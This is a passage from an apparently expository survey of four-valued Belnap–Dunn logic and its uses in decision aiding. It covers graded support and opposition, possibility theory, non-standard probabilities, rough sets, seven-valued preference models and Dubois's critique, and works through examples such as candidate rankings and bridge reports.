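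Öztürk and Tsoukiàs object that the new degrees are no longer shares of a whole, since they add up to 1.6 in this example. One also cannot recover b from T and B, and it is hard to interpret a statement for which B and N are both positive. Fortemps and Słowiński regard the lost support as informative. The larger of T and B is 0.5, whereas b was 0.7, and they take the difference to show how much the opposition has weakened the case. They also warn that if the method requires exact numbers, people in a negotiation will dispute the numbers instead of looking for arguments.

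For each rival of an alternative x, the ranking rule takes two degrees as the clearest evidence for x: the degree to which "x is at least as good as the rival" is T, and the degree to which "the rival is at least as good as x" is F. It sorts the degrees for all rivals from lowest to highest, then compares alternatives by leximin. This method ranks the alternative with the higher lowest degree first. If the lowest degrees are equal, it compares the next lowest, and so on.

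In Fortemps and Słowiński's main example, the presidents of three coalition parties choose a minister of education from five candidates. Each president ranks the candidates by competence and by the political tension each would cause. The support for "candidate 2 is at least as good as candidate 3" is the share of presidents who consider 2 at least as competent, and the opposition is the share who expect 2 to cause more tension. Fortemps and Słowiński keep the two separate because someone who opposes one candidate need not support another.

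| Candidate | Competence (1 = best) | Tension (1 = most) | Sorted degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 4 | 5, 2, 3 | ⅓ six times, 1 twice |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | ⅓ once, ⅔ five times, 1 twice |
| 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 5, 4 | ⅓ once, ⅔ five times, 1 twice |
| 4 | 4, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 5 | ⅓ five times, ⅔ once, 1 twice |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 eight times |

Candidates 2 and 3 tie for first place, followed by 4, 1 and 5. The published ranking puts candidate 3 alone in first place and has 1 and 4 tied, but it is based on degrees of opposition, three of which do not match the presidents' rankings.

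To break a tie, Fortemps and Słowiński compare the alternatives' degrees of B or of N and prefer lower degrees. The decision maker chooses between B and N, depending on whether they would rather face contradictory arguments or have none. Unlike the net score, this rule can treat conflict and ignorance differently, but it applies only when T and F don't separate two alternatives. In this example, candidates 2 and 3 stay tied under either option.

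### Support as necessity

Fortemps and Słowiński call b and c degrees of necessity, a term from possibility theory. This theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade did much to develop, gives each situation a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. A sentence is as possible as the most possible situation in which it is true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so a sentence is certain to the extent that its negation is impossible.

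Öztürk and Tsoukiàs (2005), in *Modelling continuous positive and negative reasons in decision aiding* and in the later version with the parliament, asked whether support can be a necessity in the standard sense. They found that it can, but that B is then always 0. The standard theory requires at least one situation to be fully possible, a condition called normalisation. If the bridge is open in that situation, "the bridge is open" has a possibility of 1, so its negation has a necessity of 0. If the bridge is closed in that situation, "the bridge is open" has a necessity of 0. So b and c can never both be positive, and the model cannot represent conflict.

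Getting b = 0.7 and c = 0.5 requires giving "closed" a possibility of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and "open" a possibility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Then no situation has a possibility above 0.5. Such measures are called "sub-normalised", and a natural interpretation is that no situation fits everything the sources have reported.

Öztürk and Tsoukiàs use the extra operations of DDT to justify dropping normalisation. In possibility theory, 1 − c is the possibility of p. Whatever is certain must be possible, so b cannot exceed 1 − c. In DDT, 1 − c is the support for another sentence, the negation of the complement of p, which can have less support than p. The condition can therefore be dropped without breaking the logic, though this does not establish that the numbers still mean "necessity" in any familiar sense. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs acknowledge one drawback, which is that the model no longer has two independent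 measures, one for certainty and one for possibility.

The standard reading also clashes with Belnap's tables for compound sentences. If nobody has reported on the bridge, the sentence "the bridge is open or it is not" has a support of 0 by Belnap's rule. In possibility theory, the same sentence has a necessity of 1 because it is true in every situation.

### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

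Suppose ten equally reliable witnesses are asked about the bridge. Four say only that it is open, two say only that it is closed, three say both, and one says nothing. As shares of the witnesses, T is 0.4, F is 0.2, B is 0.3 and N is 0.1. In total, seven witnesses say the bridge is open and five say it is closed, so b = 0.7 and c = 0.5, as in the first example. Perny and Tsoukiàs's formulas, however, give B = 0.2 and N = 0, although one witness said nothing.

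Probability theories over Belnap's logic start from such shares. According to Bílková and colleagues, Edwin Mares published the earliest known version in 1997, and J. Michael Dunn proposed in 2010 to divide the total probability of 1 among the four values. Dominik Klein, Ondrej Majer and a colleague gave the axioms that later work uses. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, state them as follows, where Pr(A) is the support for A:

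1. Pr(A) lies between 0 and 1.
2. If A entails C in Belnap's logic, then Pr(A) is at most Pr(C).
3. Pr(A ∨ C) = Pr(A) + Pr(C) − Pr(A ∧ C).

The usual axioms also give every tautology a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Belnap's logic has no tautologies, and a witness can affirm a contradiction, so these requirements disappear. The third axiom then gives, for the ten witnesses:

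Pr(p) + Pr(¬p) = Pr(p ∨ ¬p) + Pr(p ∧ ¬p) = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2

Nine witnesses have affirmed p or its negation, and three of them have affirmed both. In classical probability, the right-hand side would be 1 + 0. In general, the sum differs from 1 by the share of B minus the share of N, so a sum of 1 can mean either that there is no conflict or ignorance, or that there are equal amounts of each.

It follows that b and c alone do not determine the four shares. Those that are compatible with b = 0.7 and c = 0.5 lie in these ranges:

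| | T | B | N | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten witnesses | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lowest possible share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Highest possible share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Perny and Tsoukiàs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Fortemps and Słowiński | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Perny and Tsoukiàs's formulas give the division with the least conflict and the least ignorance, so for an analyst who has only b and c, the 0.2 for B is a minimum. Fortemps and Słowiński's formulas give the highest possible share for each value separately, so the shares add up to more than 1.

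The analyst can determine all four shares by also finding out the support for "p and not p". If it is 0.3, then B = 0.3, T = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, F = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and N is the remaining 0.1. The graded logics cannot use this information because they calculate the support for "p and not p" from b and c, as min(0.7, 0.5) = 0.5.

The same difference affects every "and" sentence. If seven witnesses say the bridge is open and six say the ferry is running, anywhere from three to six may have said both. Taking the minimum always gives six. Dunn's theory also calculates the probability of "p and q" from the probabilities of its parts, while Klein's does not. Bílková and colleagues prefer Klein's approach because they doubt that, when information is contradictory or incomplete, certainty about a compound depends only on certainty about its parts.

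Klein and colleagues proved that any assignment of these "non-standard" probabilities that satisfies the three axioms comes from an ordinary probability distribution over states in which each atomic sentence has one of Belnap's four values. The probabilities therefore follow ordinary arithmetic, although the logic of the sentences is non-classical.

In 2024 Bílková and colleagues compared a logic that gives each sentence two probabilities, for support and opposition, with one that gives it four, for T, B, N and F. They proved that each can be translated into the other without loss, and gave a complete set of axioms and rules for the four-probability logic. Checking whether a formula is valid is coNP-complete in both logics, as it is in classical propositional logic.

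### Combining sources and disagreeing doctors

In *Belief based on inconsistent information* (2020), Bílková, Frittella and colleagues consider how to merge sources that each give a degree of support and a degree of opposition. A company with a lot of sales data might take an average weighted by reliability. A cautious detective might take the lowest support and the lowest opposition, and one who fully trusts every source might take the highest of each. Taking the minimum is a graded version of consensus, and taking the maximum is a graded version of gullibility.

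For the pairs (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8), a simple average gives (0.5, 0.5), the minimum (0.3, 0.2) and the maximum (0.7, 0.8). The average hides the disagreement completely, but it always produces probabilities that satisfy the axioms, while the minimum and maximum may not. Suppose the police are certain that the bridge is open and know nothing about the ferry, while the port is certain that the ferry is running and knows nothing about the bridge. The maximum gives each statement support 1, but their conjunction has support 0 because neither source affirms it. By the third axiom, the support for "one or the other" would have to be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

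Sometimes a source cannot divide its certainty among individual outcomes. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer introduced, can assign weight to a statement such as "the patient has a or b" without splitting that weight between a and b. The belief in a statement is the total weight assigned to the statements that entail it. The third axiom becomes an inequality, because the belief in "a or b" can exceed the belief in a plus the belief in b, minus the belief in "a and b".

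Bílková and colleagues extend belief functions to Belnap's logic and apply them to a well-known puzzle. One doctor is 90% certain that a patient has disease a, gives disease b a 10% chance, and excludes disease c. Another is 90% certain of c, gives b a 10% chance, and excludes a. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for each pair of opinions, discards the incompatible pairs, and rescales the rest. Only the pair in which both doctors say b remains, so the rule assigns b 100%, even though both doctors thought it unlikely.

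In the four-valued version nothing is discarded:

| Doctors' opinions | Weight |
|---|---|
| a and c | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| a and b | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| b and c | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| b and b | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The belief in a is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, the belief in c is also 0.90, and the belief in b is 0.19. If each doctor's diagnosis also counts as a denial of the other two diseases, the belief in "a and not a" is 0.90, which makes the conflict explicit. Bílková and colleagues conclude that it would be natural to consult more experts.

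They point out that Dempster's answer is correct if the doctors are infallible. Each doctor may be a specialist who can reliably rule out one disease, which leaves only b. The four-valued result is better when either doctor could be wrong, so the analyst has to know how reliable the doctors are before choosing a rule.

All these theories need numbers that people may be unable to supply. If two people claim the same lost dog, a third person can find one claim more convincing, but it sounds bizarre to say they are 65% confident in it. In *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022) therefore developed logics that can compare degrees of certainty but not add them, including versions for incomplete and contradictory information.

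### Choosing with probabilities

The probabilities and belief functions describe evidence but do not provide a rule for choosing. The usual rule for ordinary probabilities is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add the results, and take the option with the highest total. This rule breaks down when the probabilities do not add up to 1. For example, an ambulance can try the bridge, which is worth 10 points if open and 0 if closed, or take the ferry, which is certainly worth 7.5. With the ten witnesses' probabilities, the bridge scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 7, so the ferry has the higher score. Adding 10 points to every outcome should not change the choice, but the bridge then scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 19, which is higher than the ferry's 17.5.

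The four shares add up to 1, but they aren't enough to calculate an expected value, because the ambulance will find the bridge either open or closed, never B or N. Someone must first judge how often the bridge is open when a witness contradicts herself, and how often when a witness is silent. If both answers are "half the time", the chance that the bridge is open is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.6. The ferry is then the better choice on either scale, but conflict and ignorance are again interchangeable.

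## Rough sets, preference graphs and seven truth values, from 2002

Finding out how often the bridge is open when witnesses disagree requires counting past cases. Rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982, sorts past cases instead. In 2002 Tsoukiàs showed that this sorting produces Belnap's values T, F and B, but rarely N.

### Six loan applicants

Suppose a bank knows the income and other debts of six past borrowers. Two borrowers with the same income and debts are indiscernible, so if one repaid and the other defaulted, this information can't pick out exactly the people who repaid. Pawlak approximates such a class with two sets. The lower approximation contains each borrower for whom everyone with the same income and debts repaid, so its members surely belong to the class. The upper approximation contains each borrower for whom at least one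 person with the same income and debts repaid, so its members possibly belong. The boundary consists of the people in the upper approximation but not the lower.

| Applicant | Income | Other debts | Outcome | Value of "repays" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | low | repaid | T |
| 2 | high | high | repaid | T |
| 3 | medium | low | repaid | B |
| 4 | medium | low | defaulted | B |
| 5 | low | low | defaulted | F |
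| 6 | low | high | defaulted | F |

Tsoukiàs gets the last column by counting "x repays" as told true if at least one person with x's description repaid, and as told false if at least one defaulted. T is then the lower approximation of those who repaid, F is the lower approximation of those who defaulted, and B is the boundary. N is empty because x is among the people with x's description, and x either repaid or defaulted.

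The bank can read three rules off the table:

- If income is high, the applicant will repay (certain, from 1 and 2).
- If income is low, the applicant will not repay (certain, from 5 and 6).
- If income is medium and other debts are low, the applicant may repay (possible, from 3 and 4).

"Certain" means only that nobody in the table is an exception to the rule. Tsoukiàs writes such rules as formulas of DDT so that a program can combine them with rules from other sources, such as the rule that anything that surely belongs to one category belongs to no other.

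The correspondence holds for single classes but not for compound ones. For applicant 3, "repays" and "does not repay" are both B, so "repays and does not repay" is also B in Belnap's table. Rough set theory, however, gives it the value F, because the class of people who did both is empty.

It is also debatable whether the boundary shows a conflict. Tsoukiàs notes that one could exchange the definitions, so that the boundary becomes N and B is always empty. "Repays" then counts as told true only if all of a person's look-alikes repaid, and as told false only if all defaulted. The two-threshold model of preference left the same choice open. Here the practical remedy, collecting more information, favours N. Applicants 3 and 4 contradict each other only because the bank knows so little about them, and a third column, say for type of employment, might separate them. But if the bank keeps adding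 columns, every applicant eventually has a unique description, the boundary disappears, and each rule rests on only one person.

### Blank entries

Jerzy Stefanowski and Tsoukiàs extended the method to tables with missing entries. In their version, one applicant resembles another if all the first applicant's known entries match the second's. Someone with low debts and no income entry resembles someone with low debts and high income, but the second person doesn't resemble the first. An applicant with no entries resembles nobody, not even themselves, because blanks can't be compared under the definition. The value for this applicant is N.

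The consequences are marginal, as Tsoukiàs says. Suppose a new applicant has low debts and an unknown income. The applicant resembles applicants 1, 3, 4 and 5, two of whom repaid and two of whom defaulted, so the value is B. A single missing entry therefore counts as a conflict, and only a completely blank file counts as ignorance.

N is more useful for a new applicant with a medium income and high debts. Nobody in the table fits that description, so the bank has no evidence either way. A program that shortened the third rule to "if income is medium, the applicant may repay" would hide this gap.

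### Seven values from three kinds of record

N also appears if some of the past outcomes are unknown, as when a loan is still running. Greco and Słowiński (2023), in *Pawlak, Belnap and the magical number seven*, take this route with a medical database. Each record states that the patient has a disease, does not have it, or needs more tests before anyone can say. To assess a patient, one looks up everybody with the same symptoms and notes which of the three diagnoses occur. Three diagnoses have 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty combinations:

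| Diagnoses among patients with the same symptoms | Value of "such a patient has the disease" | Belnap's value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | true | T |
| yes, open | sometimes true | T |
| open | unknown | N |
| yes, no | contradictory | B |
| yes, no, open | fully contradictory | B |
| no, open | sometimes false | F |
| no | false | F |

Ignoring the open cases wherever there is a "yes" or a "no" gives Belnap's four values. In effect, the seven-valued logic adds a third mark, "somebody has reported that it is undecided", to the marks for true and false. It has no separate truth value for a patient whose symptoms nobody else has had, because the patient's own record always counts.

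For triage, Greco and Słowiński suggest admitting the patient if the truth value is "true" or "sometimes true", sending them home if it is "false" or "sometimes false", and calling a doctor otherwise. For diagnosis, they suggest ordering more tests if the value is "unknown" and calling an expert if it is one of the two contradictory values. Neither procedure uses all seven values, and the diagnostic one uses only Belnap's four.

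One patient is enough to establish a mark, so more symptoms will become "fully contradictory" as the database grows. A disease found in 999 of 1,000 similar patients gets the same value as one found in half of them, if each group includes a healthy patient and an open case. The logic needs a tolerance for rare exceptions, like the one that improved the airline ranking.

Greco and Słowiński also point out that Jaina philosophers had a system of seven values in the fourth century BC, and that the psychologist George Miller found in 1956 that people can handle about seven stimuli at once. Miller's limit concerns short-term memory and judgments along one dimension, so it is weak support for these seven values, three of which ("unknown" and the two contradictory ones) share the middle layer and are not ranked against each other.

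### A dean compares five students

Rules can compare alternatives as well as classify them, for example "if a beats b by enough on these criteria, then a is at least as good as b". Słowiński (2023) lists such rules as one of three families of preference models, alongside value functions, which add up weighted scores, and outranking relations such as Roy's. Greco and Słowiński (2024), in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding*, apply the seven values to the other two families. Their example has a dean who compares five students from three perspectives. The first weights all subjects equally, the second gives mathematics and physics 0.4 each and the humanities 0.1 each, and the third gives them 0.3 and 0.2:

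| Student | Maths | Physics | Literature | Philosophy | Equal weights | Strongly pro-science | Mildly pro-science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 72.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 72 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 84 | 78 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 76 |

The dean is unsure of the exact weights, so each may vary by up to 15% of its value, as long as they still add up to 1. Within a perspective, "student 1 is at least as good as student 2" is true if it holds for all these weights, false if it holds for none, and unknown otherwise. Student 1's lead over student 2 is 10 times the weight of maths, plus 10 times that of physics, minus 30 times that of literature. With roughly equal weights, the lead is between −4.4 and −0.6 points, so the statement is false. In the strongly pro-science perspective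 it is between 4.25 and 5.75, so the statement is true, and in the mild one it is between −1.5 and 1.5, so the statement is unknown. Because all three answers occur, the statement is fully contradictory overall.

The other statements work the same way. Each cell below shows whether the student in the row is at least as good as the one in the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
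| **1** | – | fully contradictory | true | false | fully contradictory | 0 |
| **2** | fully contradictory | – | sometimes true | sometimes false | sometimes false | −1 |
| **3** | false | sometimes false | – | false | sometimes false | −6 |
| **4** | true | sometimes true | true | – | sometimes true | 6 |
| **5** | fully contradictory | sometimes true | sometimes true | sometimes false | – | 1 |

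In the scoring, "true" counts 1, "sometimes true" ½, "sometimes false" −½, "false" −1 and the rest 0. A student's score is the total of their row minus the total of their column. The ranking is 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. It stays the same when the dean sets the gains and losses by placing blank cards between the values to show how far apart they are.

The seven values are not needed for this ranking. Merging them first into Belnap's four gives students 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3 scores of 8, 2, 0, −2 and −8, which is the same order. Averaging each student's three totals from the table of grades also gives that order, without any truth values. The seven values are more useful for showing which comparisons depend on the perspective. But to explain why students 1 and 2 are "fully contradictory", Greco and Słowiński go back to the separate perspectives and point to the weight of literature. The dean learns more from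 the three separate answers than from the label that summarises them.

### The same students under an outranking rule

The outranking version uses the majority test from Roy's rule, with a threshold of 0.65 and an allowance of one point, but no veto. The published scores again rank the students 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, but they count as true the statements that student 3 and student 5 are each at least as good as student 1. Both statements should be only "sometimes true". In both cases, physics is the only subject that counts against the statement. Its weight in the strongly pro-science perspective can be anything from 0.34 to 0.46, so the support ranges from 0.54 to 0.66 and can fall on either side of the threshold. With the correction, students 1 and 5 tie at 0.5.

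Greco and Słowiński then estimate what share of the possible weights makes each "unknown" statement true. They draw 100,000 sets of weights at random for each perspective, and count a statement as true if it holds in at least 85% of them and as false if it holds in at most 15%. "Student 1 is at least as good as student 3" holds in only 8% of the draws in the strongly pro-science perspective, so "unknown" becomes "false" there. The statement is still "true" in the other two perspectives, so its overall value changes from "sometimes true" to "contradictory". After several such changes, students 2 and 3 swap places and the ranking becomes 4, 1, 5, 3, 2. The extra truth values therefore do not remove the sensitivity to thresholds that Roy had disliked.

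A program works out which of the seven values applies, so nobody has to choose among them when answering questions. But someone has to supply weights for every perspective, a range for those weights, a scoring rule and, in some versions, further thresholds. Alternatively, the dean can compare two pairs of students in each perspective, and the program considers all weights that agree with the answers. That is easier for the dean, but 12 of the 20 statements then come out "unknown" and students 1, 2 and 3 tie for last place.

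This version can also make a disagreement look like indifference. The dean says that student 2 is at least as good as student 3 under equal weights, and that 3 is at least as good as 2 in the strongly pro-science perspective. Since "at least as good" allows ties, neither answer makes the reverse statement false. Both statements are therefore "sometimes true", and merging them into Belnap's values gives (T,T), which is indifference.

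Increasing the number of values of S from four to seven also raises the maximum number of relations between two alternatives from ten to 7 × 8/2 = 28, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke's formula, although a particular model may never produce some of them.

Work on the seven values continues. Słowiński and Greco presented an extension to group decisions at a conference in Zaragoza in June 2025, and the University of Economics in Katowice reports that their presentation won the best paper award. The publication list of the MAESTRO Project at Poznań University of Technology includes a journal version of the preference model, submitted to *Omega*, and a 2026 paper with Gianpiero Cattaneo on the algebra of vagueness and granularity.

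### Signs at both ends of an arrow

A graph offers a way to show more without adding values. Analysts often draw a dot for each alternative and an arrow from x to y if x is at least as good as y. A missing arrow means "false", which leaves no room for B or N. In 2023 Bessouf, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Bi-oriented Graphs and Four Valued Logic for preference modelling*, proposed putting a sign at each end of the arrow, as the mathematician W. T. Tutte had done in graph theory. A plus at the tail means that there are sufficient reasons for S(x,y), and a plus at the head means that there are sufficient reasons against it:

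| S(x,y) | Sign at x (tail) | Sign at y (head) |
|---|---|---|
| T | + | − |
| F | − | + |
| B | + | + |
| N | − | − |

This is the pair notation with + for 1 and − for 0. Bessouf and colleagues usually leave out the arrows for N, so a missing arrow now means that there is no sufficient case either way, instead of "false".

The main gain is that a program can follow paths through the graph. In an ordinary graph, if arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, one can add an arrow from x to z. Repeating this until nothing changes gives the transitive closure, which helps to turn scattered comparisons into an order. The existing closure for graphs with signs at both ends made no sense for preferences. For example, B followed by N produced T. Bessouf and colleagues therefore define eight rules. Four pass on one kind of information, for instance that reasons for S(x,y) and for S(y,z) give reasons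 for S(x,z). The other four mix presence and absence, for instance that reasons for S(x,y) and no reasons against S(y,z) also give reasons for S(x,z). All eight together yield this table for S(x,z), with a dash where they give no answer:

| S(x,y) | S(y,z) = T | S(y,z) = B | S(y,z) = N | S(y,z) = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | – |
| B | T | B | – | F |
| N | T | – | N | F |
| F | – | F | F | F |

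Some entries are hard to accept. Suppose replacing the bridge is at least as good as running a ferry (T), and nobody has compared the ferry with a tunnel (N). T followed by N gives T, so replacing the bridge is at least as good as the tunnel, even though the city knows nothing about the tunnel.

The closure can also remove a veto that nobody has answered. In the city's comparison, "repair is at least as good as replacement" was B and "replacement is at least as good as the ferry" was T. From these, the table gives T for "repair is at least as good as the ferry". The direct comparison had given B, because the ferry's 45-point lead on length of service was a veto, but the new signs replace the old ones where they differ.

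Bessouf and colleagues prove that the order of applying the rules does not affect the signs on a single chain of arrows. In a graph with several routes, the order can matter. If one route from x to z consists of two T arrows and another of two B arrows, the first makes S(x,z) T and the second makes it B. Bessouf and colleagues also show that no set of more than four rules guarantees a unique result. One set that does guarantee it consists of the four rules that only add reasons, and an analyst who uses these keeps the ferry's veto.

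They also define a preference flow, which compares the signs at the two ends of each arrow. For each of the city's three plans, the flow is exactly twice the earlier net score. Like those scores, it counts B and N the same. Bessouf and colleagues leave procedures that use the hesitation directly for later research.

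## Are ignorance and contradiction truth values? The dispute from 2008

Most of these models calculate with B and N just as they do with T and F. The possibility theorist Didier Dubois objected to this in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), where he argues that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. "The bridge is open" is true or false regardless of who has reported on it. N means only that nobody has reported on it, and B that the reports disagree.

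In *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction*, Dubois (2010) acknowledges Belnap's warning that the four values describe the computer's knowledge, not the world. But Belnap also wrote that using the truth tables "tells us how the computer should answer questions about complex formulas". Dubois denies this, arguing that no table can determine the state of information about a compound sentence from the states of information about its parts.

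### One table entry, two right answers

Suppose nobody has reported on the bridge. We then cannot say whether "the bridge is open or the bridge is open" is true. But "the bridge is open or it is not" is true whatever the facts are, and every consistent source would accept it. In both sentences, "or" joins two parts with the value N, and a truth table has only one entry for that combination. Belnap's entry is N, which is wrong for the second sentence, but changing it to T would make it wrong for the first, so a different table would not solve the problem.

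Dubois traces the problem to how belief works. A dispatcher who knows that the ambulance is at the north or the south station may not know which. She then accepts an "or" sentence without accepting either part, so we cannot tell whether she accepts such a sentence just from whether she accepts each part. "And" is easier, because a consistent thinker accepts "p and q" exactly when she accepts both p and q.

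Bas van Fraassen had already found a way to allow truth-value gaps without losing "p or not p". Under his method, supervaluation, a sentence counts as true if it comes out true however one fills the gaps. The method has no truth table for "or", and Dubois thinks it is right to give up the table.

The notation makes it easy to confuse truth values with information about them. Dunn's T is the set {true}, not the value true itself. His B is the set {true, false}, and his N is the empty set. Possibility theory uses the same sets but swaps the meanings of the last two. There, {true, false} stands for ignorance, because either value may be the right one, and the empty set stands for conflict, because neither value fits all the reports.

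Dubois makes the same complaint about three-valued treatments of rough sets and about some models that use degrees of truth. Suppose we know only that a statement is true to a degree between 0.3 and 0.6. If "and" takes the minimum, the statement joined with its own negation cannot be true to a degree above 0.5, because one of the two always has a degree of 0.5 or less. But calculating with the ends of the intervals gives a range from 0.3 to 0.6, which includes the impossible degrees above 0.5.

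### Two sources that agree without the tables showing it

Conflict leads to a different error. Suppose the police say that the bridge is open (p) but the generator is not working (¬q), and the engineers say that the bridge is closed but the generator is working. The sources contradict each other on both sentences, so p and q each have the value B, and according to the table, "p and q" also has the value B. Yet both sources reject "p and q". If transferring a patient requires both the bridge and the generator, the sources agree that a transfer is impossible.

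| Police | Engineers | p | q | p ∧ q by the tables | p ∧ q according to the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, ¬q | ¬p, q | B | B | B | both reject it: F |
| p, q | ¬p, ¬q | B | B | B | one accepts it, one rejects it: B |
| p | ¬p | B | N | F | one rejects it, none accepts it: F |

The first two rows have the same values for p and q but need different values for "p and q", so again no table can give the correct value for both.

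In the last row the tables match the sources, because the engineers' denial of p is enough to reject "p and q". Dubois himself defends "B and N is F" this way.

He then shows that this entry leads the computer to deny a tautology. If p is B and q is N, the tables give F to each of the four combinations p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ ¬q. Joining all four with "or" gives F again, so the computer answers with a plain no, even though the four combinations cover every possibility. The mistake happens when the computer joins them, because the table for "or" treats denials from different sources as if one source had made them all. The engineers reject the two combinations that contain p, and the police reject the two that contain ¬p, but nobody rejects all four.

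### Told, not believed

Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied to Dubois in *Generalized truth values*. Ciucci and Dubois (2019) report in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* that Wansing and Belnap argue against treating the items of information as beliefs. Belnap's computer collects what people tell it and need not believe it. Wansing later developed this informational reading in *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic*. He distinguishes "told values" from values understood metaphysically, and describes valid inference as a flow of information in which the conclusion is told true if the premises are.

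This answers much of the complaint about "p or not p". A believer ought to accept that sentence, but a register of reports need not contain it before anybody has reported on p. Some logicians would extend the point to knowledge. *Knowledge and ignorance in Belnap–Dunn logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva, 2023) criticizes the usual logic of knowledge for implying that everybody knows "p and not p" to be false, including people who have no information about p. If knowledge has to rest on the facts a person has at hand, this credits people with knowledge they don't have.

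Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva therefore keep the four values and add a separate operator for knowledge. Like the usual definition, theirs requires p to be told true in every state the person considers possible, but it also requires p to have the same value in all of them. Otherwise someone could count as knowing p when p is T in one state and B in another, even though she cannot tell whether p is disputed.

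The reply is less successful with conflicts. If the values record what people have told the computer, "p and q" should not have a "told true" mark in the first row of the table, because nobody has affirmed it. Nobody has told the computer that a tautology is false, either. A defender can answer that only the values of atomic sentences are records, and that the values of compounds are calculated from them. This is coherent, but a dispatcher who sees B for "the transfer is possible" will naturally assume that somebody thinks it is.

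Dubois (2010) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Author's response to Wansing and Belnap's Generalized truth-values*. By 2019 the two sides were closer on belief. Ciucci and Dubois agree that one cannot treat the items in Belnap's logic as the beliefs of a single consistent reasoner, and they drop the rule that lets such a reasoner join any two accepted statements with "and".

### Keeping each report whole

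In Ciucci and Dubois's alternative, a source can say anything as long as it does not contradict itself. Its report corresponds to the set of situations that fit everything it has said. For example, three atomic sentences allow eight situations, and a source that says only that the bridge is open leaves four of them possible.

To assess a statement, the computer checks whether any single report entails it and whether any single report entails its negation. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no gives Belnap's four pairs again: (1,0) means the statement is supported, (0,1) rejected, (1,1) conflicting and (0,0) unknown. Unlike in Belnap's logic, the computer works out the pair for a compound statement directly from the reports, not from the pairs for its parts.

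Ciucci and Dubois call the function behind these pairs a Boolean capacity. It assigns 1 to a statement if some report entails it, and 0 otherwise. Three conditions define such functions:

- A contradiction gets 0.
- A tautology gets 1.
- If a statement gets 1, so does everything that follows from it.

Every function that meets these conditions corresponds to a collection of consistent reports, and one can recover every report from the function except those that another report makes redundant. The method therefore keeps a contradiction from spreading without deleting either side.

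Their main example has three sources and the letters a, b and c. With the dispatcher's facts in place of the letters, where r again stands for "the ferry is running", the reports are:

- Source 1: The bridge is open or the generator works, and the ferry is not running.
- Source 2: The bridge is closed, and the ferry is running exactly if the generator works.
- Source 3: The bridge is open and the ferry is running.

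| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Whole reports | Belnap's tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: the bridge is open | silent | rejects | accepts | B | B |
| r: the ferry is running | rejects | silent | accepts | B | B |
| q: the generator works | silent | silent | silent | N | N |
| p ∧ r | rejects | rejects | accepts | B | B |
| p ∧ r ∧ q | rejects | rejects | silent | F | F |
| p ∧ ¬r | silent | rejects | rejects | F | B |
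| p ∨ r | silent | silent | accepts | T | B |
| p ∨ q | accepts | silent | accepts | T | T |

For the last column, Ciucci and Dubois let the sources report only on atomic sentences, so the either-or statement from source 1 and the link between ferry and generator from source 2 are lost. This does no harm here because source 3 affirms p. Without source 3, the tables would give "p or q" the value F ∨ N = N, although source 1 asserts it. Keeping several set-ups, as Belnap does, would restore the T, but it would not change the two rows in which the methods disagree, because p and r would still both be B.

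The row for "p or r" matters most to an ambulance driver, who wants to know whether there is any way across the river. The whole reports give T, since source 3 says there is a way and nobody says there isn't. But if source 1 is right about the ferry and source 2 is right about the bridge, there is no way across, a possibility the driver could infer from the B in the tables but not from the T.

The better answer therefore depends on how sources go wrong. If one source is right about everything and the others are unreliable, keeping the reports whole makes sense. If each source makes occasional mistakes about single facts, like Belnap's generally reliable informants, a true picture may combine half of one report with half of another. In the same way, the police and the engineers both ruled out the transfer, so F correctly summarises their reports, but the transfer is still possible if the police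 are right about the bridge and the engineers are right about the generator.

### What it costs to keep reports apart

Keeping reports apart also means that the computer does not put them together when it should. In each row below, p and q both have the value T:

| Reports | p ∧ q |
|---|---|
| The police say p and q. | T |
| The police say p. The hospital says q. | N |
| The police say p. The hospital says q. The engineers say "not both". | F |
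| The police say p and q. The engineers say "not both". | B |

Sometimes the values of p and q leave all four values possible for "p and q". Ciucci and Dubois draw up tables that list every value a compound may have. The table for "and" has a single value only where one part is F, or where one part is B and the other N.

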